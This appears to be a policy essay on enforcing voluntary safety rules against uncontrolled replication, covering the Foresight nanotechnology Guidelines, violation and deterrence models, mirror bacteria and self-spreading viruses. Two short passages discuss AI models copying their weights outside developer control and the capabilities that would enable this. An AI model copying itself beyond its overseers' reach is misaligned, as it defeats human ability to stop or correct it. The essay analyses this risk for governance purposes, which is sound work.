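# Enforcing Voluntary Safety Rules for Dangerous Technologies: The Case of Uncontrolled Replication

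## The rule against uncontrolled replication

The Foresight Guidelines are voluntary safety rules for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. The Foresight Institute, an educational nonprofit in California, first published them in 2000. Their central rule forbids machines that can copy themselves in the natural world. Nobody had built such a machine at the time. The Guidelines are the clearest attempt to write down a rule against uncontrolled replication, and they openly acknowledge how hard it would be to enforce.

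A replicator is a machine, organism or program that can make a working copy of itself. Replication is uncontrolled when it continues outside the setting its makers control and they cannot reliably stop it. Scientists and companies have promised several times not to let this happen, with molecular machines, engineered organisms and, more recently, AI systems. Most of these promises are voluntary safety policies, which the organisations had no legal duty to adopt. Many laboratories and countries would also have to follow them, including some that never made such a promise.

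### Why people feared an escaped replicator

Eric Drexler, who founded the Foresight Institute, popularised the idea of molecular machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The basic device was the assembler, a machine about the size of a bacterium that would pick up individual molecules and join them according to a program. One assembler could not make anything of useful size, so a manufacturer would need an enormous number of them. The obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers. If every machine makes one copy per cycle, a single machine becomes about a trillion after forty cycles.

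The same arithmetic made people afraid. A machine that could copy itself using ordinary plants or soil could keep spreading outside the factory, and Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario soon became known as grey goo. The worry was older than the field. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces it to writers of the 1910s and quotes a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson called self-reproducing machines, unwisely used, a "rapid road to ecological disaster".

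*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007) cites an estimate by the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas that runaway self-replicating machines could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week. The same work by Freitas also suggested that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a list of five capabilities a runaway machine would need: it must move about, keep a protective shell, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever chemicals it meets, and build new machines from the result. A device inside a factory needs only the last of these. Nobody would combine all five in one tiny machine by accident, but physics does not seem to rule out doing it deliberately.

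### From Monterey to version 6

The Guidelines came out of a workshop that the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation, held in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The participants included Drexler, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Neil Jacobstein, who later took over the drafting. Reynolds (2003) writes in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that the participants consciously modelled the text on the rules biologists had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and that the result was closer to advice for people who write regulations than to regulations.

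In April 2000, while the group was still debating whether the draft was ready for a wide audience, *Wired* magazine printed an essay by Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared a new danger, self-replication, and that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work. The institute invited Joy to a session in May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The first public version of the draft, numbered 3.7, came out in June.

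The nanotechnology firm Zyvex endorsed the guidelines at once. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the company's head wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge of adherence before they paid for advanced work. But two Zyvex scientists had helped draft the guidelines, so the endorsement was hardly independent. Dyson, an outsider, found the text "a bit too cautious".

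In version 4, dated September 2004, Jacobstein recast the document as scorecards on which developers, industry and governments would rate themselves. He also incorporated a new paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who argued that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines. A factory could instead use small specialised machines, each of which, once removed, would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket", as the Foresight Institute put it. Version 5 appeared in October 2005 and version 6 in April 2006, in time for a presentation to a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology regulation. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) admitted that the original aim of having research sponsors endorse and adopt the text had met resistance, because open talk of long-term risks and of regulating industry "made acceptance difficult".

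### What the rule forbids

The first development principle in the Foresight Institute's 2000 text is that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." This limits what replicators can do but allows people to build them. A laboratory could make any number of replicators, provided they could not copy themselves outside it, for instance because they needed an artificial "vitamin" or instructions broadcast from a transmitter.

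By 2004 the drafters wanted more. Designs for molecular manufacturing were to use no self-replicating machines, and developers were to avoid any other use of them except in approved and controlled circumstances. That required a definition, and in version 6 Jacobstein applied it to what he now called an autonomous replicator. Such a device must contain both

1. materials-processing and fabrication mechanisms sufficient to build devices like itself, and
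2. design instructions, with mechanisms to interpret them, sufficient to direct that building.

Version 4 had used nearly the same words for any "self-replicating machine". Adding the word "autonomous" allowed a class of permitted devices. A machine that depends on broadcast instructions lacks the second component, so it is not an autonomous replicator, however well it copies itself.

The 2000 principle and the 2006 definition differ slightly in scope because the definition does not include the environment. A machine that carried its own tools and blueprints but ran only on an artificial fuel would count as an autonomous replicator under the definition. The principle would permit it, because it could never copy itself in a forest. Anyone enforcing the rule would first have to choose between these readings.

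### Compliance and enforcement

Suppose that a professional society publishes a code requiring laboratories to build only replicators that need an artificial nutrient not found in nature, so that one that escapes cannot keep copying itself. The code is **soft law**, a term for guidelines, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no government enforces directly. A laboratory whose machines all need the nutrient is in **compliance** because its behaviour conforms to the rule, whether the director is conscientious or merely finds such machines cheaper to build. **Monitoring** means collecting information about what the laboratory does, such as how much of the nutrient it buys and how many machines it has. **Verification** means using that information to judge whether the laboratory complies. If its purchases fall by half while the number of machines doubles, the staff may have found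 a recipe that uses less of the nutrient, or they may have built machines that no longer need it. **Enforcement** means imposing consequences that penalise a violation or stop it, as when the society expels the director, a funder withdraws a grant, or a court orders the machines destroyed.

Each of these can happen independently of the others. A laboratory may comply when nobody is watching, and a society may be certain of a violation but have no power to act on it.

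Reynolds was optimistic about soft law. He argued that if people in a field consider a rule morally binding, every colleague becomes a kind of regulator and may notice misconduct that an official never would, and the rule can hold where formal law cannot operate. He added that soft law would not be sufficient on its own. The Foresight Institute's Guidelines stated in 2004 that soft law "may be, in some instances, as effective as" hard law. By 2006, Jacobstein had strengthened this to "at least as effective". He presented this as a premise, and both versions use the same main precedent, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on genetic engineering.

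The Guidelines' wording on enforcement hardly changed in six years. They predicted that they would one day be specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework, which might include laboratory certification, random open inspections, professional guidelines and peer pressure, insurance requirements, and stiff legal and economic penalties. Certification and inspection are mostly ways of finding out about violations, whereas peer pressure, insurance and penalties are mostly consequences. The Guidelines did not specify which body would certify or inspect laboratories. They conceded that enforcement would be "inherently imperfect" and relied on deterrence through unpredictable inspections and swift, predictable penalties. A laboratory weighs its gain from a violation against the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, and random inspection keeps that chance above zero everywhere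 without an inspector in every building.

The 2000 text also contains a commercial sanction. Under it, governments, companies and individuals who refuse to follow responsible principles should, if possible, have less access to patents, technology and markets. The sanction works only while those who follow the rule own something the others need.

The authors warned that people would ignore guidelines they regarded as excessive, or take their research underground. Reynolds describes a related effect among regulators, who tend not to enforce very severe rules. The US workplace safety agency, for example, worked under a demanding statute and had set controls on only ten of the many toxic substances in workplaces. Jacobstein saw no guarantee that limits on research in open and democratic countries would slow the work elsewhere, and pointed to China's active programme. Governments can guard the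 rare materials that nuclear weapons need, but molecular machines could run on carbon, which is abundant.

Both warnings are plausible, but they rest mostly on analogy, and some of the support is poor. Freitas and Merkle quote Reynolds on a British act of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, supposedly with the result that German missiles later fell on London and not the reverse. But the missiles came some seventy years after the act, and much else happened in between. A more awkward problem is that the warnings weaken the case for the authors' own list. Inspections and penalties heavy enough to deter a determined laboratory may also persuade it to hide or move abroad.

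### Was the rule premature?

Lewis (2009) objected that the drafters had copied a precedent that did not fit. When biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, the technique already existed, and they had to show that they could use it safely. Self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal that most scientists doubted. Any working system was still decades away, and none of the research due in the next ten years required advice on how to stop machines from escaping. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) supports his view of the science. Its committee found it hard to evaluate whether such manufacturing was feasible because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated experimentally, and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what the systems would eventually do.

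The focus on self-replication also had a drawback. It took up nearly half of the Guidelines, by the count of the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt (quoted by Lewis), even though the Guidelines treated self-replication as unnecessary. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, came to regard the whole scenario as an "obsolete distraction" from likelier dangers such as new weapons.

The defenders had answers. The Foresight Institute had announced in 2000 that the technology was decades away and counted this as an advantage because it left time for discussion. Reynolds thought early guidelines would work as an inoculation. In his view, the US Congress tends to discover a technology through alarming news stories and then legislate in haste, and it does less damage if careful people have already thought the matter through. Drexler and Phoenix had doubts about the scenario but still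 held that a ban on building dangerous replicators was right. Such a ban gives up little if nobody has a good reason to build them.

A 2003 House bill provided a limited test of the inoculation theory. Its drafters used the Guidelines in wording an amendment, and the resulting statute, published on the US government's GovInfo service, ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into nature. The National Research Council carried out the study, but its committee concentrated on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, which companies were already selling.

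Lewis's objection means that the Guidelines have no record of success or failure, though it does not show that the rule was wrong. No laboratory could build a replicator, so none could break the rule, and nobody learned whether peer pressure or an insurance policy would have stopped a laboratory that could.

### Organisms and AI systems

The objection that the rule is premature does not apply to organisms, because they already replicate. The biologists' version of the rule has two parts, which Reynolds explains as physical containment (precautions against escape from the laboratory) and biological containment (using organisms that cannot survive outside it). The 2000 principle is roughly biological containment applied to machines. A newer version of the rule concerns mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. A number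 of scientists want nobody to create them. The 2006 definition only partly fits biology. It covers bacteria, which have their own molecular machinery and genetic instructions, but excludes viruses, which spread well even though they rely on the machinery of the cells they infect.

AI systems fit the definition even less. A program has instructions but no means of fabrication; it runs on computers that other people built. Copying an AI model means copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto another machine with enough computing power to run them. The older wording from 2000 is more useful here, if "uncontrolled environment" can mean any computer outside the developer's control. Some AI companies now address self-copying in their safety frameworks, the published policies that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Freitas and Merkle recount that when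 Freitas proposed an international moratorium on self-replicating machines in 2000, he exempted software simulations as essential preparatory work, and organisms because the NIH guidelines already covered them. Hughes considered organisms, nanomachines and AI together. He welcomed professional codes as a first step that could provide more time, but thought international agencies with the power to verify and enforce compliance were needed.

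## Why a few violators can defeat the rule

In version 6 of the Foresight Guidelines, Jacobstein argued that a ban on molecular manufacturing might fail even if almost everyone obeyed it. A 100% effective ban could in theory avoid some of the dangers, but one that was 99.99% effective might leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. He therefore preferred moderate controls and defences against anyone who broke them.

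Whether 99.99% compliance is good enough depends on how harm grows with the number of violators. If one factory in ten ignores a limit on smoke, the air is still much cleaner than it would be without the limit. Nuclear weapons are a little like this too. Jacobstein credited international cooperation with partly limiting their spread, and each country that doesn't acquire them reduces the danger. But a machine that copies itself in the wild spreads without anyone building more. The first violator may do most of the damage and a second may add little, so the harm would depend mainly on whether anyone breaks the rule at all.

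### The chance of at least one violation

Suppose that n laboratories could each build a forbidden replicator, and that each has the same probability p of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. One laboratory complies with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n comply with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one violation is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

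If ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of violating the rule in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 200 such laboratories, it is about 87%. To bring that down to 1%, each of the 200 would have to reduce its own chance of a violation to about one in 20,000.

| Chance of violation per laboratory per year | 10 laboratories | 200 laboratories | 10,000 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
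| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Jacobstein did not say what the 0.01% was a share of. If it is each laboratory's yearly chance of a violation, a world with 200 capable laboratories would face a 2% risk a year, which is bad but leaves time to act. With 10,000 capable workshops, a violation in any given year would be more likely than not. His pessimism is therefore much better justified for a cheap, widespread technology than for one that only a few rich institutions can afford.

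Real laboratories do not act independently, because they read the same journals, depend on the same funders and sometimes race each other. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no laboratory has any reason to break the rule, and that in the tenth some discovery gives each of the 200 a 10% chance of doing so. The average is still 1% a year, but the yearly chance of at least one violation falls from 87% to about 10%, because violations are concentrated in the tenth year, when about twenty laboratories would break the rule. Differences between laboratories raise the chance instead. If 198 would never violate and two certainly would, the average is again 1% but a violation is certain, so the average compliance rate alone is not enough to calculate the risk.

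The formula also counts every violation as a disaster, but people may be able to contain some releases. If they contain a fraction c of them, p becomes p(1 − c). If each of 200 laboratories has a 1% chance of a violation each year, and people contain nine in ten releases, the chance of at least one uncontained release is about 18% a year.

Two viruses that kill rabbits suggest how hard containment can be. In 1952 a retired French physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits with myxoma virus on his enclosed estate and expected the disease to stay there. Within four months an infected carcass turned up 50 km away, and within a year the disease had killed an estimated 45% of France's wild rabbits. In the 1990s Australia was keeping a second virus, rabbit calicivirus, in a quarantine compound on an island. *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a review of a history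 by the scientist Brian Cooke, reports that the virus crossed 3 km of sea to the mainland and that a programme designed for that emergency failed to stop it. New Zealand's agriculture ministry refused permission to import the same virus on 2 July 1997. Somebody smuggled it in anyway, and in August it was killing rabbits on South Island farms. *1997*, an Otago Daily Times news report of the discovery, states that ministry staff were already saying privately that they could not eradicate it.

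Not every release takes hold. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* recounts that myxoma virus spread poorly in early Australian field trials, held in dry country without mosquitoes. Domestic rabbits, which settlers brought to Australia from 1788 onwards, also spread only locally. The rabbits that overran the continent descended from a small group of wild rabbits imported in 1859. Failed invasions attract less attention than plagues, so the famous cases probably exaggerate the danger of any single release. Still, the people responsible in France and Australia knew their virus and wrongly expected to contain it.

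### Well-meaning violators

So far we have only assumed a value for p. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derived one from honest mistakes. They imagined several people who want only what is best for everyone, any of whom can carry out a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some error. If the project is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one person wrongly thinks it beneficial. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

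Suppose the true value of the project is −1, where zero means neither good nor harm. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. A person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. This requires an error greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The formula for at least one violation then gives a probability of 58% for five people and 97% for twenty.

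Nobody in this example is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item less.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real example. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

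The curse is much weaker when the danger is obvious. If the true value is −3 and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of twenty people goes ahead is only about 3%. But estimates for a technology that nobody has built may be far less accurate. If the standard deviation of the errors also rises to 3, the chance returns to 97%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. If five people put the −1 project to a majority vote and respect the result, the chance that it goes ahead drops from 58% to about 3%. People who cannot communicate can require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act, because their own decision matters only if everyone else has held back. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should proceed on any estimate above zero, while each of four people should wait for an estimate above 1. That would cut the chance of a mistake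 on the −1 project from about 50% to 9%. Partly for this reason, the forum essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. The objection is fair, but the correction requires people to know roughly how many others could act and to accept that their own enthusiasm is evidence of error, and a voluntary rule cannot count on either.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a more basic objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance. Another forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and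 that older societies perhaps deferred to authority so much that the curse happened to correct for it. For replicators, a simpler answer is that a good project wrongly delayed can usually go ahead later, whereas nobody can recall a replicator that is already spreading.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to agree on rules. When every party must consent, the most pessimistic one decides the outcome. If a treaty's true value is +1 and each of twenty governments judges it with the same errors as before, there is a 97% chance that at least one vetoes it.

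### When a penalty deters

Someone who breaks a rule for advantage should be easier to influence than someone who breaks it on principle. Let G be the gain from the violation, q the probability that somebody detects and punishes it, and L the loss that the punishment inflicts. A violator who weighs only these will comply if

q × L > G

Suppose a company would earn $5 million from a forbidden product and inspectors catch one violation in ten. The penalty must then exceed $50 million. If the company is worth only $20 million, no fine will do, because bankruptcy caps the loss and the expected penalty is at most $2 million. Inspectors would have to catch more than one violation in four. (In practice q also depends on how hard the violator tries to hide.)

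To deter a violation, a punishment has to take away at least as much as the violator would gain. It does not have to be fair or match the harm to everyone else. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this point about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A mild penalty may therefore be enough for a laboratory with little to gain, even when the danger is enormous.

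Penalties are a weaker form of enforcement when the harm is irreversible, because they come afterwards. An inspector who finds an illegal factory can close it as well as fine the owner. Once replicators are spreading in the wild, closing the laboratory doesn't stop them, and a fine can only discourage the next violator. A tax authority that deters 99 out of 100 potential cheats has done well, but a single violator may be enough to start uncontrolled replication.

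The condition also fails for people who do not expect a penalty to hurt them. A terrorist who plans to die loses nothing by a prison sentence, and a government might hope that a new weapon would make it too powerful to punish. Others expect to be thanked. A French court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs in 1955, but the honorary head of the forestry service gave him a gold medal the following year. In New Zealand, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998) still attributed the smuggling to "a person or persons unknown" more than a year after the virus was discovered. New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague* describes three local men who, almost eleven years after the discovery, asked its writer how they could be sure that talking would not get them prosecuted. People clearly still feared prosecution, but that fear had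 not kept the virus out.

### What a violator would gain

For molecular machines, G looks small as long as the rule covers only autonomous replicators, which Jacobstein thought manufacturers could do without. The remaining potential violators are people who want a replicator as a weapon, and he thought a sophisticated group could build one, though with considerable difficulty. G would be larger if a treaty restricted molecular manufacturing as a whole, because countries that ignored it would gain an economic and military lead over those that complied.

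The gain from mirror bacteria seems smaller still. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) say the clearest benefit would be a way to produce mirror-image molecules for medicines, but chemists can already make such molecules without bacteria. They estimate that creating the bacteria would take more than ten years, though an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that. They knew of nobody who was trying, and several scientists who once pursued the goal now oppose it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, mirror bacteria would probably escape containment and could harm people and crops everywhere, including the maker's own. Neither that danger nor the small benefit would deter a group that wanted to cause such harm.

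For AI, the gain from breaking the rule could be large, even though a developer has no obvious use for copies it cannot switch off. A model that can work for days without supervision, rent computers and install software may be very useful to the developer, and a model would need much the same abilities to copy itself outside the company. Testing and security also take time, so a company that skimps on them may reach customers before a more careful rival. A company is therefore tempted to skip precautions while building something valuable, even if it sincerely intends to prevent escape. Governments that expect a military advantage face a similar temptation. If G runs to billions of dollars, a penalty that would deter a university laboratory is a minor business expense.

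### Why states comply

The reasoning so far treats violations as deliberate. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the changes take time. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the others were developing countries without the expertise to collect the figures. Punishing them would have produced no data, so the members set up a group of experts, who recommended technical help.

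Chayes and Chayes concluded that a treaty can survive some violations if compliance stays at an "acceptable level". Most American police forces similarly tolerate average highway speeds perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. The Soviet Union built a radar some 700 km from its nearest border, although the 1972 treaty on missile defences required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The United States protested for years but kept the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to remove the radar. One illegal radar did not upset the strategic balance, but a single uncontained replicator could do permanent damage before any government could protest. The acceptable level for this rule is therefore close to perfect compliance.

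Downs and colleagues doubted that the good record of compliance proved much. They imagine a school official who cuts orchestra rehearsals and finds no more wrong notes at concerts, because the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise mostly sign treaties that require little of them. The 1979 SALT II agreement on nuclear arms allowed each side's arsenal to grow by 50–70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In Downs and colleagues' model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the preferences they assumed, but regardless of those preferences, each party gains more by cheating when a rule requires more.

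They also pointed to plain cheating. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%, which neither ambiguity nor poverty explains. But several arms agreements at the end of the Cold War count against their view, because they made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggested that these cuts were less demanding than they looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This explanation is plausible, but it conveniently dismisses the best counterexamples. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that their belief in general compliance was a working assumption.

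The illegal spread of a rabbit virus in New Zealand gives some support to each side, although the violators were individuals. The ban was clear and farmers needed no special capacity to obey it, yet many normally law-abiding people helped to spread the virus. To that extent, they broke the ban deliberately for gain. But the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment also blamed years of policy. The government had left landowners to pay the full cost of killing rabbits and had encouraged them to expect a biological remedy. It then found that the virus posed no threat to people or other species, but refused to approve it, largely because it was unsure whether the virus would work and who would manage it. The review warned that biosecurity laws "have to be self policing", and so depend on people thinking they are fair.

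A ban on building replicators requires only restraint, which even the poorest state can manage. The original Foresight principle, which allows replicators that cannot copy themselves outside the laboratory, also requires competence. A laboratory may violate it because staff misread the rule or because their safeguard fails. Suppose each of 200 laboratories has a 1% yearly risk of a violation, and such mistakes account for four-fifths of that risk. A penalty that stopped every deliberate violation would lower the chance of at least one violation a year from 87% to only 80%. Downs and colleagues could fairly reply that the proportions are not fixed. If someone discovered a profitable use for mirror bacteria, deliberate violations could soon outnumber mistakes.

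## Defining a violation, and who may change the definition

Before anyone can punish a laboratory for breaking a rule, people have to agree on what counts as breaking it. Suppose a code forbids "dangerous steps towards" a mirror bacterium. A laboratory makes a long mirror protein and calls it a drug candidate, but critics say that making it violates the code. An inspector could not settle the dispute, because both sides agree about what the laboratory did. The code has to state where the forbidden work begins, and someone needs the authority to interpret it.

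### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

Alone in a flask, a mirror bacterium would behave like the ordinary strain it was copied from. The common bacterium *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and so could its mirror image. The danger comes when it meets other life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that many immune systems might fail to stop it. Bacteria regularly get through the skin and the gut lining, and the body normally clears them,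 but immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that the body displays to its immune cells, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally prey on bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium either, so it might spread like an invasive species with few enemies.

Most of the group had been sceptical at first, but they concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary. They also rejected dependence on an artificial nutrient, which the Foresight Guidelines had accepted as a safeguard in 2000. Evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and somebody could fairly easily engineer the dependence out of a dependent strain.

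Some scientists think the danger of mirror bacteria is overstated. The biochemist David Perrin points out in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". The evidence on antibiotics favours the warning. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, cites simulations in which few existing drugs would work, though he finds the evidence on immune evasion less certain. These doubts weaken the forecast of catastrophe more than the case for restraint, because the bacteria would offer few benefits, as WHO also concludes in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

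Support for a ban grew during 2025. Participants at a February conference named after Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's central biosafety committee examined the December analysis and supported its main findings. Scientists met again in Paris, Manchester and Washington. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But in February 2026 Ireland found no moratorium yet in place. The following month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a global forum to define "red lines". More than a year after the warning, there was wide agreement that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but very little agreement on which earlier step to forbid.

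### Where to stop

Adamala and colleagues proposed two stopping points short of a living cell: a mirror genome, and a full set of mirror proteins or an equivalent set "sufficient to enable the construction of a mirror cell". They wanted no new limits on making individual mirror molecules. But nobody knows which proteins would be sufficient, because nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts. A laboratory with nine-tenths of a plausible list could therefore deny that it had a sufficient set, and ten laboratories could each make a tenth of the list.

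Two of the signatories, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, wrote *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* with a philosopher and two ethicists. They complained that a reader could take the warning to permit everything up to the last trivial step, or to forbid almost any biochemistry. They wanted a line that everyone could see and that marked a difference people cared about. Their model was a line that has held for about fifty years in human gene editing, between changing a patient's own cells and changing cells whose DNA passes to descendants. A line between "serious" and other diseases would be much weaker, because people disagree about whether deafness, for example, is serious.

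Zhu (2025), a researcher at Westlake University in Hangzhou, argued in *Nature* against broad limits on basic research. Zhu instead proposed a checkpoint after which governments could write rules, when scientists first assemble an ordinary, self-replicating cell from biological parts.

| Stopping point | Who discusses it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ribosome made from scratch | Devaraj and colleagues | Would block useful research unrelated to mirror life |
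| Ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from parts | Zhu | Leaves the rules to be written late |
| Mirror ribosome | Devaraj and colleagues | Would give up an efficient way to make mirror drugs |
| Mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Nobody knows what set is sufficient |
| Membrane around mirror machinery | Devaraj and colleagues | Very close to a cell |
| Mirror cell that cannot reproduce outside the laboratory | Devaraj and colleagues | One failed safeguard from disaster |

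Most of the argument concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the machine in every cell that reads genetic instructions to assemble proteins. Chemists now make mirror proteins by joining pieces, which is so slow that Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one fragment of about 470 amino acids. A mirror ribosome could produce short mirror proteins in large numbers, which would speed up the search for drugs that last longer in the body. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and is still years from success.

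Zhu opposes limits mainly because mirror cells are still a distant prospect. Making one would require hundreds or thousands of reversed components, many of which biologists have not yet characterised, and these would have to be folded and assembled correctly. Zhu compares a ban now to banning alternating current long before cities were electrified, and argues that if such remote dangers justified a moratorium, much of chemistry, physics and computer science would need one too. Because a mirror cell is so much harder to make than an ordinary one, Zhu expects there would still be time to legislate after the checkpoint, when scientists would know more. Zhu does accept some rules, and has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment not to create dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness.

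Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the December 2024 warning and co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, thinks that a line should not sit "just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. He told BBC Science Focus that research was already eroding some of the possible lines before anyone had discussed them. Rules can also take decades to negotiate. The United Nations began work on atomic energy in 1946, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Ireland puts the creation of mirror life between 10 and 30 years away. If negotiations on mirror life took as long as those on nuclear weapons, Zhu's checkpoint would work only if the mirror cell came more than two decades after the ordinary one.

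Ellington doubted the danger, but he suggested at a September 2025 workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. The National Academies' proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), outline his reasoning. Biologists already make proteins in test tubes using mixtures of purified parts. If a mirror version of such a mixture could make all its own parts, including new ribosomes, someone might put it inside a membrane and get something close to a cell. Another speaker, Joel Schneider, thought significant hurdles might remain even then.

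Devaraj and colleagues don't recommend a particular line, but they think it would be "crystal clear" if a scientist had made a mirror ribosome. That seems a little optimistic. The machine Zhu's group wants to build would lack many of the usual chemical modifications and would make only proteins of up to about 300 amino acids, so its makers could argue that it was not really a ribosome. A workable rule would probably have to describe performance, for instance by banning any mirror machine that reads mirror RNA and makes proteins longer than 100 amino acids. The mirror ribosome still looks like the best candidate, because an expert could test for it and chemists could go on making mirror drugs by the slower method.

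Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would start with a simpler promise not to do research specifically intended to create mirror life. Few scientists would object. But the rule depends on intentions, and two laboratories could run the same experiment, one to make drugs and the other to make a mirror cell. It would work best where researchers have to write down their aims, as in grant applications. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that openly proposed to build mirror cells, and a funder could recognise such a proposal at once.

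### Self-spreading viruses

Virologists had an unwritten rule against releasing self-spreading viruses. In this debate, the term means viruses that scientists have modified and that then pass from animal to animal. Such a virus could carry a vaccine to wild animals that people cannot catch and inject. Around 2000, Spanish researchers tested one against two rabbit diseases on a small island off Menorca, and it spread to many rabbits they had not vaccinated.

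Writing in *Science* in 2022, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues argued that virologists had for decades regarded self-spreading viruses as too genetically unstable to use safely outside a contained facility. They thought this norm was eroding. Funders in the United States and Europe were paying for new work, and some researchers now treated eventual release as an ordinary goal. No single step in this change was plainly a violation, since neither modeling a self-spreading vaccine nor funding research on one infects anything by itself. The norm was also unwritten, so nobody could cite specific wording that a project had violated.

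Developers of the vaccines, among them Daniel Streicker, James Bull and Scott Nuismer, answered that policy should rest on evidence, and that experiments in containment could provide it. A vaccine that spread among wild animals might suppress diseases such as Lassa fever before people caught them. The developers also proposed using viruses that normally infect only one species and designing some vaccines to spread weakly.

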